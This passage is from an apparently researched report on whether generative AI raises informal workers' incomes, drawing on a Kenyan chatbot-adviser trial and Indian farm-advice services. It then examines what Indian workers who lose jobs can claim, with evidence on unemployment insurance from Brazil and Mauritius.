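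India's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot handled about 2.7 million queries in 186 days after the government added more advanced AI, according to the World Bank. Farmers were asking about a government income-support scheme, not about farming. The chatbot may have helped some of them get money they were owed, but that is different from raising their earnings.

Improvement at a task is better but still indirect evidence. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who practised with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their business plans, while those who didn't scored 60.5%. Only 52 students took part, and a good business plan doesn't guarantee a profitable business.

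### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured revenue and profits directly. The researchers recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook adverts and gave 322 of them, chosen at random, free use of an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The other 318 got business training guides, which owners rarely use. The businesses included food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and cybercafes, and most made $15 to $340 a month in profit.

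The adviser used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The researchers instructed it to avoid costly or high-tech ideas and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. About 85% of owners with access used it at least once, and the average owner received about 24 suggestions.

The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began. They combined weekly and monthly revenue and profits into one index, and compared owners who had started above and below the median. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with the range of values that fit the data.

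| Owners | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable change |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, estimates the weaker owners' loss at nearly 10%. This loss is more certain than the stronger owners' gain, whose estimated range includes zero.

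Weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. When describing recent changes to their business, about 53% of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with about 41% of those without it. Stronger owners more often reported changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

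A discount can easily reduce profit even when it brings in customers. Suppose a woman buys snacks for ₹14 each and sells 100 a day at ₹20, which earns her ₹600. If she cuts her price to ₹18, she makes only ₹4 on each snack and has to sell 150 a day to earn the same.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and it relies on what owners chose to write in surveys. Answers to the researchers' planned questions about management, technology and innovation showed no clear pattern.

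The owners were also unusual. Their median age was 26, about half had finished college, and 36% already used ChatGPT every week. If many of them struggled to pick out the good advice, an older street seller with little schooling might struggle more, though she might also know her trade far better than someone who has run a business for a year.

### Would a newer model help more?

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer bad suggestions and could get more details about the business from the owner before answering. But its advice would still depend on what the owner typed, and the owner would decide what to do with it.

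*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI in university teaching, reviews why AI helps weaker workers in some studies and not in others. These workers tend to gain most when the AI passes on expertise they lack or does a task it can do reliably. In customer support, for example, novices can use it to copy the methods of the best agents. The Kenyan owners had to judge open-ended advice for themselves. On this view, a tool that tells a seller how much stock to buy could help her more than one that offers five ideas for growing her business.

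An older chatbot trial in Kenya is consistent with this. Mehmood (2024) tested text-message training that taught owners specific practices, such as checking competitors' prices before setting their own. After three months, owners' adoption of the recommended practices was 0.33 standard deviations higher, and their businesses were doing better. Younger owners got most of the benefit. The two trials differ in too many ways to prove that set lessons work better than open-ended advice, but it would be cheap to test a chatbot with lessons against one without them.

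Newer trials should help settle the question. In Tanzania, a trial due to end in December 2026 is testing voice lessons and a generative AI voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners, according to IPA's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI*. A Ugandan trial of AI mentoring, registered as *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026), runs until December 2027. In Chile, *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests whether a short course on generative AI and basic business practices helps very small firms.

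### Better advice for farmers

Farming is a more promising use of AI because many farmers have nobody to ask for advice. India has about one public farm adviser for every 5,000 farmers, although its own guidelines call for one per 400 to 1,100, depending on the region. Visits and training can cost $30–$35 per farmer a year, according to the World Bank, while automated phone advice can cost as little as $0.15.

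The largest reported gains come from weak comparisons. Users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4–1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it, and profits 2.7–4.7 times their own earlier profits. The World Bank warns that farmers who choose such a service may already be better managers or have better access to fertiliser. Good weather or higher crop prices could also explain part of the rise in profits.

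In Ethiopia, more than 50,000 farmers received fertiliser advice tailored to their own plots instead of standard recommendations, and the World Bank reports a 38% increase in wheat yields. The Bank calls this the clearest illustration of what farm-level advice can do but doesn't describe a randomised comparison.

*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger trial from India, in which 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha were randomly assigned to receive or not receive a phone advice service called Ama Krushi. Farmers with the service had modestly higher yields and were much less likely to lose their crop. The benefits were concentrated in areas hit by certain weather shocks. In one dry year, severe crop loss was 21% lower among farmers with the service, according to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and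 thrive*.

The World Bank includes this trial in its evidence on AI, which is misleading. According to Samagra's *Transforming Agricultural Extension in Odisha* (2025), Ama Krushi began in 2018 with automated phone calls. It added AI later, and the profit estimates use data from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The trial is good evidence that timely advice helps rice farmers, but it doesn't show that a chatbot gives better advice than a recorded message.

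The gains were also small in money terms. Devex reports $9–$15 of extra farm profit for every dollar spent. If the service costs $0.15 per farmer, that is $1.35–$2.25 per farmer a year (roughly ₹125–₹210), less than half a day's pay for a man in casual labour. The estimate covers only the benefits in areas with too much rain, so the full gain is probably larger, and a farmer who saves a crop gains far more than the average. The service is well worth its cost, but an average gain of this size would not lift a family out of poverty.

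The best Indian figures for a newer AI tool come from its developer, the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI). Its chatbot, PaddyMitra, recommends fertiliser doses for individual fields. Gakhar, Bharti and Sahoo report that in the main 2025 season, yields in Odisha were about 7–12% higher with PaddyMitra's recommendations than with farmers' usual practice. The net return rose from $448 to $561 a hectare, so a farmer with half a hectare would gain about $57.

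That would be a useful addition to a small farmer's income, but Gakhar and Bharti say IRRI launched the chatbot on WhatsApp in September 2025. By then, farmers would normally have planted that season's rice and applied much of the fertiliser. So the comparison may show only that the recommendations work in the field, not that farmers get the same results using the chatbot themselves.

AI weather forecasts can also help farmers decide how much to risk. *India reaps AI gains but job risks loom* (IANS, 2026) reports that some farmers who received them in the southern state of Telangana raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others saved up to $560. Both responses can be sensible, since farmers should plant more if they expect good rain and hold back if they expect a drought. These are the largest effects, so the average farmer probably gained much less.

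A chatbot's bad advice could lose a farmer more money than its good advice brings in. The World Bank warns that a chatbot may invent a pesticide dose, or give a farmer in Bihar advice that suits Kenya's Rift Valley. By IRRI's figures, a farmer who lost a whole crop to one wrong answer would need more than 11 good seasons with PaddyMitra to make up for it. Developers can reduce the risk by having the chatbot use checked local information and send difficult questions to an expert, although the expert's time adds to the cost.

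### Who gets the benefit

AI can raise one seller's earnings without raising the total earnings of informal workers. Suppose ten women sell vegetables on the same street. Each takes in ₹2,500 a day and keeps ₹500 after paying for her stock. One of them uses AI to write better adverts and sells 15% more, which adds ₹75 to her daily income. If all her new customers used to buy from her neighbours, the other nine lose ₹75 a day between them. A researcher who compared her with a seller in another city would record a 15% gain and miss the neighbours' loss.

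Other uses of AI have different effects on the street:

| What changes each day | Combined income of the ten sellers | Customers' savings |
|---|---|---|
| One seller takes 15% more trade from her neighbours | No change | None |
| All ten waste ₹75 less stock and keep their prices | +₹750 | None |
| All ten waste ₹75 less stock, and competition lowers prices by the same amount | No change | ₹750 |
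| All ten cut prices by 5% and sell the same quantity | −₹1,250 | ₹1,250 |

In the last row, each woman loses a quarter of her income because a small price cut comes entirely out of her margin. None can safely keep her old price, since her customers could walk a few metres to a cheaper stall.

The Kenyan trial can't show which of these outcomes is most likely. The business owners who took part were spread across the country, so few would have competed with one another, and the researchers didn't survey their rivals. Otis and colleagues acknowledge that if many more businesses used AI, price competition could increase and profits could fall. They also suggest that good practices could spread and help other businesses.

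Cutting waste or offering a service that nobody nearby provides can increase informal workers' total earnings, while discounts and adverts mostly move customers from one stall to another. But competitors can copy a good idea, so the first cafe in a neighbourhood to rent out gaming equipment may do well until three others start doing it.

Lower prices still benefit customers, many of whom are informal workers. A labourer's family that spends ₹100 a day on vegetables would save ₹5 a day if prices fell by 5%. AI could therefore raise living standards among informal workers as a whole while lowering the earnings of those who sell vegetables.

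One farmer's better harvest is too small to affect the price, so farmers don't compete for customers in quite the same way. But if every farmer in a district grows 10% more tomatoes and the price falls by 12%, their income falls by about 3%. A family that eats its own rice keeps the whole benefit of a better harvest, while a sharecropper who owes half the crop to a landlord keeps half.

Casual workers are in a weaker position because someone else usually owns what they produce. If an AI tool helps a labourer finish a ten-day job in eight days, he loses two days' pay, or ₹910 at the average male wage, unless he can find other work or charge more. An electrician who sets his own price for each repair can earn more by fitting more jobs into a day, if enough people need repairs.

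### Language, phones and literacy

Many of the people who could benefit from advice can't easily use the tools that provide it. Older farm apps were designed for farmers who could read and owned smartphones. A generative AI system can hold a conversation in a local language, even over a basic phone. The World Bank's claim that, as a result, "the interface itself ceases to be a barrier" is too optimistic.

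Speech systems need clear audio. In a Rwandan study of AI in health care, nearly a quarter of recordings of patient consultations were inaudible or incomplete. A vegetable market is probably noisier than a clinic. The software also has to recognize local dialects and the words each trade uses for its tools and materials.

Some people also need help from another person before they trust a digital service. Rwanda sent trainers into rural communities and taught nearly 42,000 people basic digital skills. More than three-quarters of them said their skills had improved. Such programmes seem worthwhile, but they require staff, so getting people to use a chatbot well costs more than just running it.

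### India's plan for 490 million informal workers

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), published in October 2025, proposes a national mission called Digital ShramSetu to bring AI and other new technologies to informal workers. It describes what the mission might provide by 2035:

- A home carer could keep digital records of her jobs and training that a new employer could verify.
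- A "smart contract" would release her wages automatically as she completed each stage of the work.
- A carpenter who struggles to read could apply for loans and government schemes by speaking in his own dialect.
- A weaver could ask an AI system why her threads keep breaking.
- A farmer could rent a powered suit that makes lifting easier, and use small robots for sowing and weeding.

Automatic payment could help a worker collect wages she has already earned if her employers pay late or not at all. But the employer would have to agree to a contract, and a family that hires a carer by word of mouth may prefer to pay cash. Digital work records could help her get a better job or a loan, though if two carers apply for the same job, the records may only determine which of them gets it.

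The roadmap sets an extremely ambitious goal of raising informal workers' average annual income from $1,800 in 2025 to $5,500 in 2035 and $14,500 in 2047. Reaching the 2035 target requires growth of nearly 12% a year for a decade. NITI Aayog expects incomes to reach about $6,000 in 2047 at current growth rates, so to meet the 2047 target the plan would have to make them about 2.4 times as high as they would otherwise be. The 15% gain among the stronger Kenyan owners is uncertain and far smaller than that, and the Odisha trial found only a modest rise in yields.

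Digital ShramSetu was still a proposal when NITI Aayog published the roadmap, and the main text gives no budget. The timetable sets aside the period to 2027 for writing a charter and setting up the mission's governance, followed by pilots from 2027 to 2029 and then a national rollout. Even if the mission is on schedule, its pilots can't yet have shown whether the tools raise incomes.

Suryamurthy argues in *NITI Aayog's Roadmap Aims to Formalize India's 490 Million Informal Workers* that the plan faces major structural obstacles. NITI Aayog partly agrees, saying that technology alone can't remove the barriers informal workers face, according to IANS's *NITI Aayog unveils roadmap on AI to empower 490 million informal workers*. The roadmap also lists weak local support and tools that fail in field conditions as risks.

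In the appendix, NITI Aayog rates the feasibility of adopting new technology as low for both farmers and farm labourers, partly because they rely heavily on manual methods. Each group makes up an estimated 20–25% of the people the plan covers. The robots and powered suits are therefore meant for some of the workers NITI Aayog considers least likely to adopt them.

The pilots could still produce useful evidence, since NITI Aayog proposes to track workers' median monthly income as well as sign-ups. To learn whether AI made a difference, evaluators would need to compare those workers with similar people who didn't get the tools, because incomes may rise anyway in an economy growing by about 6% a year. In a pilot for street sellers, they would also need to survey nearby sellers.

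## What does an Indian worker who loses a job receive today?

India has a small unemployment insurance scheme, which covers about one worker in 15 and pays half of lost wages for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime. Some other workers are legally entitled to severance pay. People in villages can ask the state for manual work, but a street vendor in a city gets nothing to replace her lost income.

### Half pay for 90 days

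The benefit comes from the Employees' State Insurance Corporation (ESIC), a public insurer that mainly provides medical care and sick pay. Employers pay it 3.25% of wages and employees pay 0.75%. It insures nearly 40 million workers, according to Business Standard's *ESIC notifies new rules under labour codes, eases benefit claims process* (2026). An insured worker who loses her job can apply to a scheme called Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that the scheme pays 50% of wages for up to 90 days, according to Emkay Global's *ESIC extends Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana Till June 2027* (2026).

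The worker must have lost the job against her will, according to the news site Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). She may therefore lose the benefit if her manager talks her into resigning. She must also have spent enough time in insured work, but official sources differ on how much. In a notice, ESIC (2025) says it cut the requirement from two years to one in July 2021, while the government's guide, myScheme's *Atal Beemit Vyakti Kalyan Yojana*, still gives two years. Someone with 18 months of contributions should probably apply anyway.

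ESIC has long insured only employees who earn up to ₹21,000 a month, which is less than the average salaried man earns. The scheme is therefore more likely to cover call-centre agents and data-entry clerks than software testers, who usually earn too much to join.

It is also temporary. The government started it as a two-year pilot in July 2018 and has kept extending it, according to India Education Diary's *Dr. Mansukh Mandaviya Chairs 194th Meeting of Employees’ State Insurance Corporation (ESIC)*. The latest extension ends on 30 June 2027, so a clerk who loses her job to AI in 2028 can't count on it.

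Recent official figures for claims and spending are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge whether eligible people get the money. The scheme would be cheap even if many did. A full claim by someone on ₹20,000 a month costs ₹30,000, so 100,000 such claims a year would cost ₹3 billion, or ₹75 per insured worker.

ESIC has an older and potentially more generous scheme, the Rajiv Gandhi Shramik Kalyan Yojana, for people who lose work when an employer closes or cuts staff. ESIC has described the scheme as paying an allowance for up to two years, though the scheme has required a longer record of contributions. It was still running in June 2025, when ESIC let its director general accept some applications made more than 12 months after the job loss, according to The Week's *ESIC rolls out SPREE scheme to expand ESI coverage across India* (2025). An insured worker whose firm replaces her with software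 should ask about this scheme before claiming from the other one, which she can do only once in her life.

Neither scheme helps a graduate who never gets a first job. When an MP asked in 2024 whether the government would create an allowance for unemployed young people, the labour ministry pointed to the benefit for insured workers (Lok Sabha, *Allowance for Unemployed Youth*, 2024). Some states are more generous. West Bengal will start paying an allowance to unemployed young people in February 2027, according to Deshbandhu, a Hindi newspaper.

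### Severance pay and a reskilling fund that pays cash

India replaced 29 older labour laws with four codes, which came into force on 21 November 2025. Under one of them, the Industrial Relations Code, an employer that dismisses a worker it no longer needs must give a month's notice, or a month's pay instead, plus 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. This applies to workers with at least a year of continuous service, and a final part-year of more than six months counts as a full year.

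The employer must also pay 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund for each worker whose job it cuts. The fund passes this money to the worker within 45 days, whether or not she takes a course. Half a month's wages wouldn't pay for much training, so in practice the fund is a small addition to severance pay.

These rules don't cover managers or better-paid supervisors. They also don't apply when a fixed-term contract runs out, so a company can avoid severance pay by hiring people for a year at a time and not renewing their contracts. Factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers need government permission before they cut jobs, but offices don't, so the employers most likely to replace staff with generative AI face the fewest obstacles.

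Severance pay favours long-serving workers, but the best evidence of AI's effects in South Asia concerns entry-level work. A call-centre agent who loses her job after six months gets neither severance pay nor unemployment relief.

### What gig workers and registered informal workers can claim

The Code on Social Security is also in force, and ESIC issued new regulations under it in November 2026. The regulations make sickness and maternity claims automatic and simplify injury claims, according to Business Standard. The Code requires app companies to pay 1–2% of annual turnover into a social security fund for gig workers, up to 5% of what they pay those workers.

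That limit leaves little room for income support. If a company pays a rider ₹15,000 a month, it owes the fund at most ₹750 a month for him, or ₹9,000 a year. Even if the fund spent all of that on income support and none on health or old-age benefits, it would replace less than three weeks of his pay.

For other informal workers, the Code requires the central and state governments to create schemes but doesn't give them a fixed benefit to claim. Their main option is to register on e-Shram, a national database that the labour ministry opened in August 2021. More than 300 million people have registered. A worker registers with her Aadhaar number (India's biometric identity number) and declares her occupation, skills, education, address, bank account and a broad income bracket. People who already belong to ESIC or the main provident fund can't register.

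Registering with e-Shram, the government's database of informal workers, gives a vegetable seller an account number and makes it easier to apply for other government schemes, each with its own conditions. The government also gave early registrants accident cover of up to ₹200,000. Registration doesn't entitle her to a payment if she loses work, and the government couldn't easily use e-Shram to decide when to pay her, because it doesn't track what she earns from month to month. The database could still be valuable in a crisis, since the government would have bank details for a large share of the people it wanted to help.

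### A guarantee of 125 days

In villages, the government offers work instead of insurance. Under a 2005 law known as MGNREGA, every rural household could ask for 100 days of unskilled manual work a year, such as digging ponds. Parliament passed its replacement, the Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act, in December 2025, and the new law took effect on 1 July 2026, according to News On AIR's *Centre notifies implementation of Viksit Bharat* (2026). The bill raised the guarantee to 125 days, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, and kept the rule that a state must pay an unemployment allowance if it doesn't provide work within 15 days.

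Town and city residents can't use the guarantee. It also limits days of work per household, not per person, so a family that already uses all its days gets no more when a member who lost a clerical job moves back.

Few households reach the limit on days of work. Households in the old scheme worked an average of 43 days in 2025–26, down from 50 a year earlier, and the average has not exceeded 52 since 2008–09, according to The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026). A higher limit helps only the households that come close to it. At the new scheme's average wage of ₹283 a day, 125 days of work would bring in about ₹35,400 a year, and 43 days would bring in about ₹12,200.

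That wage figure comes from a government factsheet reported in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). It is 38% below the average for men's casual labour and 10% below the average for women's, which helps explain why women make up 62% of the workers. It is also below the scheme's ₹300 minimum, as reported in The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA*. Workers on public sites are often paid by how much they dig, so some may be earning less than the full rate.

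### Who pays when more people need work

The change in funding may matter more than the extra 25 days. Under the old law, central funding was supposed to follow demand for work. The new law gives each state a set allocation, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Most states must pay 40% of the cost, plus all spending beyond the allocation.

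Suppose a state plans ₹10 billion of work, with the central government paying ₹6 billion and the state ₹4 billion. If office closures in the cities send migrants home and demand for work rises by 20%, the total cost rises to ₹12 billion. The central government still pays ₹6 billion, so the state's bill rises by half, to ₹6 billion. A state that is losing tax revenue at the same time would have a strong reason to offer less work.

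States may already be short of money for the scheme. According to The Pioneer, the central government has provided ₹957 billion for July 2026 to March 2027 and expects total spending of more than ₹1.51 trillion. This implies that states will contribute over ₹550 billion. But Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, puts the states' burden at ₹353 billion, four times what it was before. If states have budgeted the lower amount, the scheme will be smaller than the central government says. Experts quoted in Down To Earth's *VB-G RAM G receives Rs 95,692 crore* expect the allocation to pay for 52 days of work per household. That would match the best years of the old scheme but is less than half of what the law promises.

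### The first months of the new scheme

The new scheme provided far less work in its first month than the old one had a year earlier. Using official data, The Wire (2026) found that days of work fell from 153.3 million in July 2025 to 76.7 million in July 2026, and households with work fell from 14.2 million to 6.9 million. The rural development ministry put the July 2026 total at about 90 million days, which would still be a fall of 41%. An opinion piece in The Quint (2026) put the fall at over 70%, but it calculated the 2025 figure by subtracting one cumulative total from another. The result can include work from earlier months that officials recorded late.

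*Rural jobs fall in VB-G RAM-G's first month, Centre cites sowing pause* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the government blamed the fall on a pause for sowing, the monsoon and the change of systems, while outside experts thought one month was too early to judge. The law lets states stop the work for up to 60 days a year in the busiest farming seasons. A pause is defensible if farmers are short of workers at the time, as they were in Odisha's busy months, but it would hurt a family that can't find farm work.

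Later figures suggest that the experts were right to wait. The scheme recorded 112.9 million days of work from 1 July to 20 August, and the total reached 316.9 million by 24 September. The average between 20 August and 24 September was 5.8 million days of work per day, up from about 2.5 million in July, though late record-keeping may exaggerate the recovery. The September total also comes to only about three days in 12 weeks for each of the 109 million active workers on the scheme's books, though many of them may not have asked for work.

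Digital checks can exclude people who ask for work. About 9.5% of active workers had not completed an electronic identity check before the changeover (Down To Earth, *MGNREGA to formally cease from July 1*). The same share of the new scheme's list would be roughly 10 million people. A coalition of rural workers' groups also says that facial-recognition attendance has shut people out and that officials still owe wages (Nitnaware, 2026, *Rural workers’ groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*).

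### Three people who lose an income

Suppose a company in Pune buys an AI system to answer customer calls. It then cuts the jobs of an insured call-centre agent who earned ₹20,000 a month and an uninsured worker who earned ₹15,000 a month through a labour contractor. Both had worked there for four years. A woman who sells snacks outside the building also loses much of her trade because fewer people work there. The table shows what each of the three can claim, counting 15 days' pay as half a month's.

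| Claim | Insured agent | Contract worker | Street vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice pay | ₹20,000 | ₹15,000 on paper | None |
| Severance pay | ₹40,000 | ₹30,000 on paper | None |
| Reskilling fund | ₹10,000 | ₹7,500 on paper | None |
| Unemployment relief | ₹30,000 over 90 days | None | None |
| Total | ₹100,000 | ₹52,500 on paper | None |

The agent's total equals five months' pay, but 70% of it depends on her employer paying what it owes. If the company goes bankrupt or gets her to resign, she may receive much less. After 90 days she gets nothing more from the unemployment scheme, even if she loses another job later, unless she qualifies for the older scheme.

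The contract worker has the same right to severance pay as the agent if he can prove that he worked there and that the contractor dismissed him instead of letting a fixed term expire. Without a written contract, he may have little evidence beyond bank transfers and colleagues' word. Most people in his position would probably take the next job they could find before a labour tribunal ruled.

ESIC has tried to enrol such workers. The Ministry of Labour & Employment describes a drive from July to December 2025 to register employers and employees outside the system, and an amnesty from October 2025 to September 2026 to settle disputes with employers. But a worker first insured at the end of December 2025 wouldn't have a full year of insured work until the end of 2026. The Week reported that ESIC also cut the maximum charge on late contributions from 25% a year to 1% a month. ESIC expects the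 simpler charge to encourage employers to comply, though the lower rate also makes paying late cheaper.

The vendor has no employer or insurer to claim from. If the city recognises her as a street vendor, she can apply for a first government-backed loan of up to ₹15,000. The loan would help her restock or move her cart to a busier street. If she stays where she is, she will have to repay it out of lower takings, because the office workers will still be gone.

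All three could ask for public work if they moved back to a rural household. The vendor could do so without proving that she had lost anything, so the guarantee is the only one of these schemes that fits her situation. But her family would earn only about ₹12,200 over the year if it got the average 43 days of work. She would also have to give up her pitch in Pune to do her share.

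## Would unemployment insurance and retraining work where most jobs are informal?

Unemployment insurance can work in a country with many informal workers, but it mostly helps people who lose formal jobs. Evidence from Brazil and Mauritius suggests that many claimants take informal work without the government noticing and keep drawing benefits, but that this wastes less money than economists expected. Retraining has a weaker record, and AI makes it harder to know what to train people for.

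### Claiming benefits while working off the books

Suppose an insured call-centre agent loses her job and starts cooking meals for her neighbours. No payroll record shows this work, so her benefit continues. If a registered company hires her, it reports the hire to the government and the benefit stops. She therefore has a reason to turn the company down, or to ask it to hire her informally until her benefit runs out.

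*Informal Labor and the Efficiency Cost of Social Programs* (Gerard and Gonzaga, 2016) calls this fear the conventional wisdom. The fear has led some policymakers to prefer schemes in which workers save for their own unemployment.

But the agent might have spent those months cooking meals even without a benefit. If formal jobs are scarce, most people who lose one will go a long time without another, whatever the government pays them. Insurance changes behaviour only among those who could have returned to a formal job sooner, and there may be few of them.

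Economists compare the two groups with a ratio called the efficiency cost:

efficiency cost = cost of changes in claimants' behaviour ÷ cost if nobody had changed their behaviour

If extending unemployment benefits would cost $100 with no change in behaviour, and people who delay formal work add another $30, the efficiency cost is 30/100, or 0.30. Informal work can raise or lower this ratio. It gives claimants another way to stay out of formal employment, which raises the numerator, but if many would return to formal jobs slowly anyway, the denominator is also higher.

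### An extra month of benefits in Brazil

In the years Gerard and Gonzaga studied, Brazil gave dismissed formal workers up to four monthly payments if they had more than 12 months of formal work in the previous three years, and up to five if they had more than 24. Gerard and Gonzaga compared workers on either side of the 24-month line. The two groups were alike in age, education and the share of their wages that the benefit replaced, so any jump in outcomes at the line should come from the fifth payment. The main comparison used records of nearly two million layoffs between 2005 and 2009, leaving out people with 22 to 24 months of service because the data didn't show exactly which of them qualified.

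Among every 100 claimants, the longer entitlement led to about 86 extra monthly payments. Roughly 73 of those would have gone out even if nobody had changed their behaviour, and 13 went out because people stayed away from formal jobs for longer. Claimants also spent 0.243 fewer months in formal work over the next three years, which would reduce the contributions that pay for the scheme. Per claimant, the calculation is

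efficiency cost = (0.126 + 0.086 × 0.243) ÷ 0.735 = 0.20

The 0.086 is the number of people on benefits per private formal employee. It is used to convert lost months of formal work into lost contributions. For each dollar that reached people who would have qualified anyway, changes in behaviour cost another 20 cents. Two American studies that Gerard and Gonzaga cite imply a cost of more than a dollar.

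The difference arises mainly because Brazilians are slow to return to formal work. More than 80% of those entitled to five payments used all five, while about 35% of American claimants used up their benefits, which typically last 24 weeks. In Brazil's six largest metropolitan areas, 48% of those who claimed at the first opportunity still had no formal job ten months after losing their last one, long after the payments had ended. Formal workers who had never qualified for benefits were at least as slow to return.

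Claimants responded to the incentive. Among those who claimed promptly, the share finding a formal job more than doubled in the month their benefits ran out. But in a household survey, the share of dismissed workers finding any kind of job did not rise at that point. Some claimants had probably been working informally and switched to formal work when the payments stopped. Five months after dismissal, about 36% of workers had no job at all and 78% had no formal job, which suggests that around 42% were working informally.

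The critics are right about what many claimants do, but they overestimate the cost, because most of these people would not have had formal jobs anyway.

Within Brazil, the efficiency cost was about 25 cents in the states with the least informal work and 10 cents in those with the most. States differ in other ways too, but the pattern held after adjusting for unemployment and workers' characteristics. If it holds elsewhere, this kind of waste becomes a bigger concern as an economy becomes more formal.

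In 2009, Brazil gave two extra months of benefits to people who had lost jobs in December 2008 in 42 combinations of industry and state. Gerard and Gonzaga, in *Online Appendix for “Informal Labor and the Efficiency Cost of Social Programs”*, estimate a similar efficiency cost for this different policy, about 17 cents. Many workers learned of the extension only after several months without a job, which may have weakened their response.

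### Why a study of Argentina reached the opposite conclusion

González-Rozada and Ruffo found that unemployment benefits in Argentina had a relatively large effect on the rate at which people found formal jobs, and concluded that informality worsens the incentive problem. Gerard and Gonzaga object that a large percentage change in a very low rate can involve few people.

Suppose benefits cut the monthly chance of finding a formal job from 4% to 2% in one country and from 30% to 24% in another. The chance falls by half in the first country and by only a fifth in the second. But out of 100 people, the number still without a formal job after a month rises from 96 to 98 in the first country and from 70 to 76 in the second, so the insurer pays two more people in the first and six more in the second. The number of people drawing benefits determines the cost, so Gerard and Gonzaga have the better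 argument.

### False layoffs

Brazil's results are less reassuring about who claims benefits. Workers first qualified after six months in a job, and reported layoffs jumped at exactly that point. An employer and a worker can both gain from a false layoff, in which the worker draws benefits while staying on informally and the employer stops paying payroll taxes.

Gerard and Gonzaga found no such jump at 24 months, so they used that cutoff for their test. Their 20 cents is therefore the cost of extending benefits for fairly established workers. A new scheme that people could join after a few months might cost more. Governments with poor records would also find it harder to check claims. *How to Fund Unemployment Insurance with Informality and False Claims* (Ndiaye, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in Senegal.

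India's once-in-a-lifetime limit on claims curbs such abuse, but it also denies help to honest workers who are laid off twice. Brazil instead let workers claim again only if their layoffs were at least 16 months apart, which discourages repeated false layoffs without excluding anyone permanently.

### How much a benefit is worth to the person who gets it

Insurance with a low efficiency cost is worth having only if dismissed workers need it. They need it a great deal if formal jobs are hard to get and informal ones pay badly, but not if they can easily find informal jobs as good as their old ones. Dismissed workers in Brazil return to formal work slowly, which could happen in either case.

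Liepmann and Pignatti (2021), in *Welfare Effects of Unemployment Benefits When Informality Is High*, distinguished between the two in Mauritius, where about 56% of workers are informal. Mauritius's scheme pays 90% of the old wage for three months, 60% for the next three and 30% for the last six, within upper and lower limits. They linked benefit and social security records to a household survey, so they could see informal jobs and household spending as well as formal work. They compared people who had lost a formal job after at least three years with similar people who had kept theirs.

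Three years after the job loss, household consumption was still about 33% lower than before and the worker's monthly wages were 48% lower. Overall employment had recovered within two years, but many people had moved permanently into informal jobs. These workers cut their spending more than people who remained unemployed, which is strong evidence that they took informal work because they had nothing better.

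A year after losing their jobs, around 40% of recipients were working informally while still getting benefits, which an inspector might see as fraud. Their low spending suggests that the benefit was topping up a poor wage, and that stopping the benefit would have hurt them without creating formal jobs.

Liepmann and Pignatti used the cap on benefits to measure the efficiency cost. Benefits rise with a worker's previous wage up to the cap, then stay flat. If larger benefits delay people's return to formal work, the relationship between previous wages and time on benefits should change at the cap. They estimated an efficiency cost of 0.28.

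They weighed this against the value of insurance, using the approximation

value of insurance = risk aversion × fall in consumption

Risk aversion here measures how quickly an extra rupee loses value to a person as she gets richer. The estimate used for this comparison is that consumption fell by 28.1% while people were out of work. If risk aversion is 2, an extra rupee is worth about 56% more to a claimant than to someone with a formal job. That is twice the efficiency cost of 28%, so a higher benefit would be worthwhile. If risk aversion is 1, the extra value to the claimant and the efficiency cost are almost equal.

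The published version, *Welfare effects of unemployment benefits when informality is high* (Liepmann and Pignatti, 2024), is more cautious. It finds a welfare gain from higher benefits in Mauritius if risk aversion is above 2, even on conservative estimates. The true value is uncertain, so the case for higher benefits is good but depends on an assumption about how risk-averse people are.

Mauritius is much richer than India, and protected jobs are scarcer in India than in either Mauritius or Brazil. The reasoning should still apply to insured Indian workers. An insured clerk in Patna is probably less likely to find another formal job than a clerk in São Paulo, so paying workers like her for five months instead of three would probably delay few returns to formal work.

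### What Brazilians did with severance pay

Lump-sum severance avoids the incentive problem because a worker who finds a job the next day keeps the money, but a worker who stays unemployed has to make it last.

In *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, Gerard and Naritomi studied how workers in the state of São Paulo spent their severance pay. The state rewarded shoppers for putting their identity numbers on receipts, which left a detailed record of their purchases. The economists matched anonymous spending data for about 400,000 workers with employment records. Workers dismissed without cause were due lump sums averaging 4.73 months' wages, in addition to unemployment insurance.

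The workers' spending rose by about 35% when they lost their jobs, then fell and ended up 14% below what it would otherwise have been. In theory, a worker who expected to be 14% poorer could have covered the gap for almost three years with 4.73 months' wages (4.73 ÷ 0.14 = 34 months).

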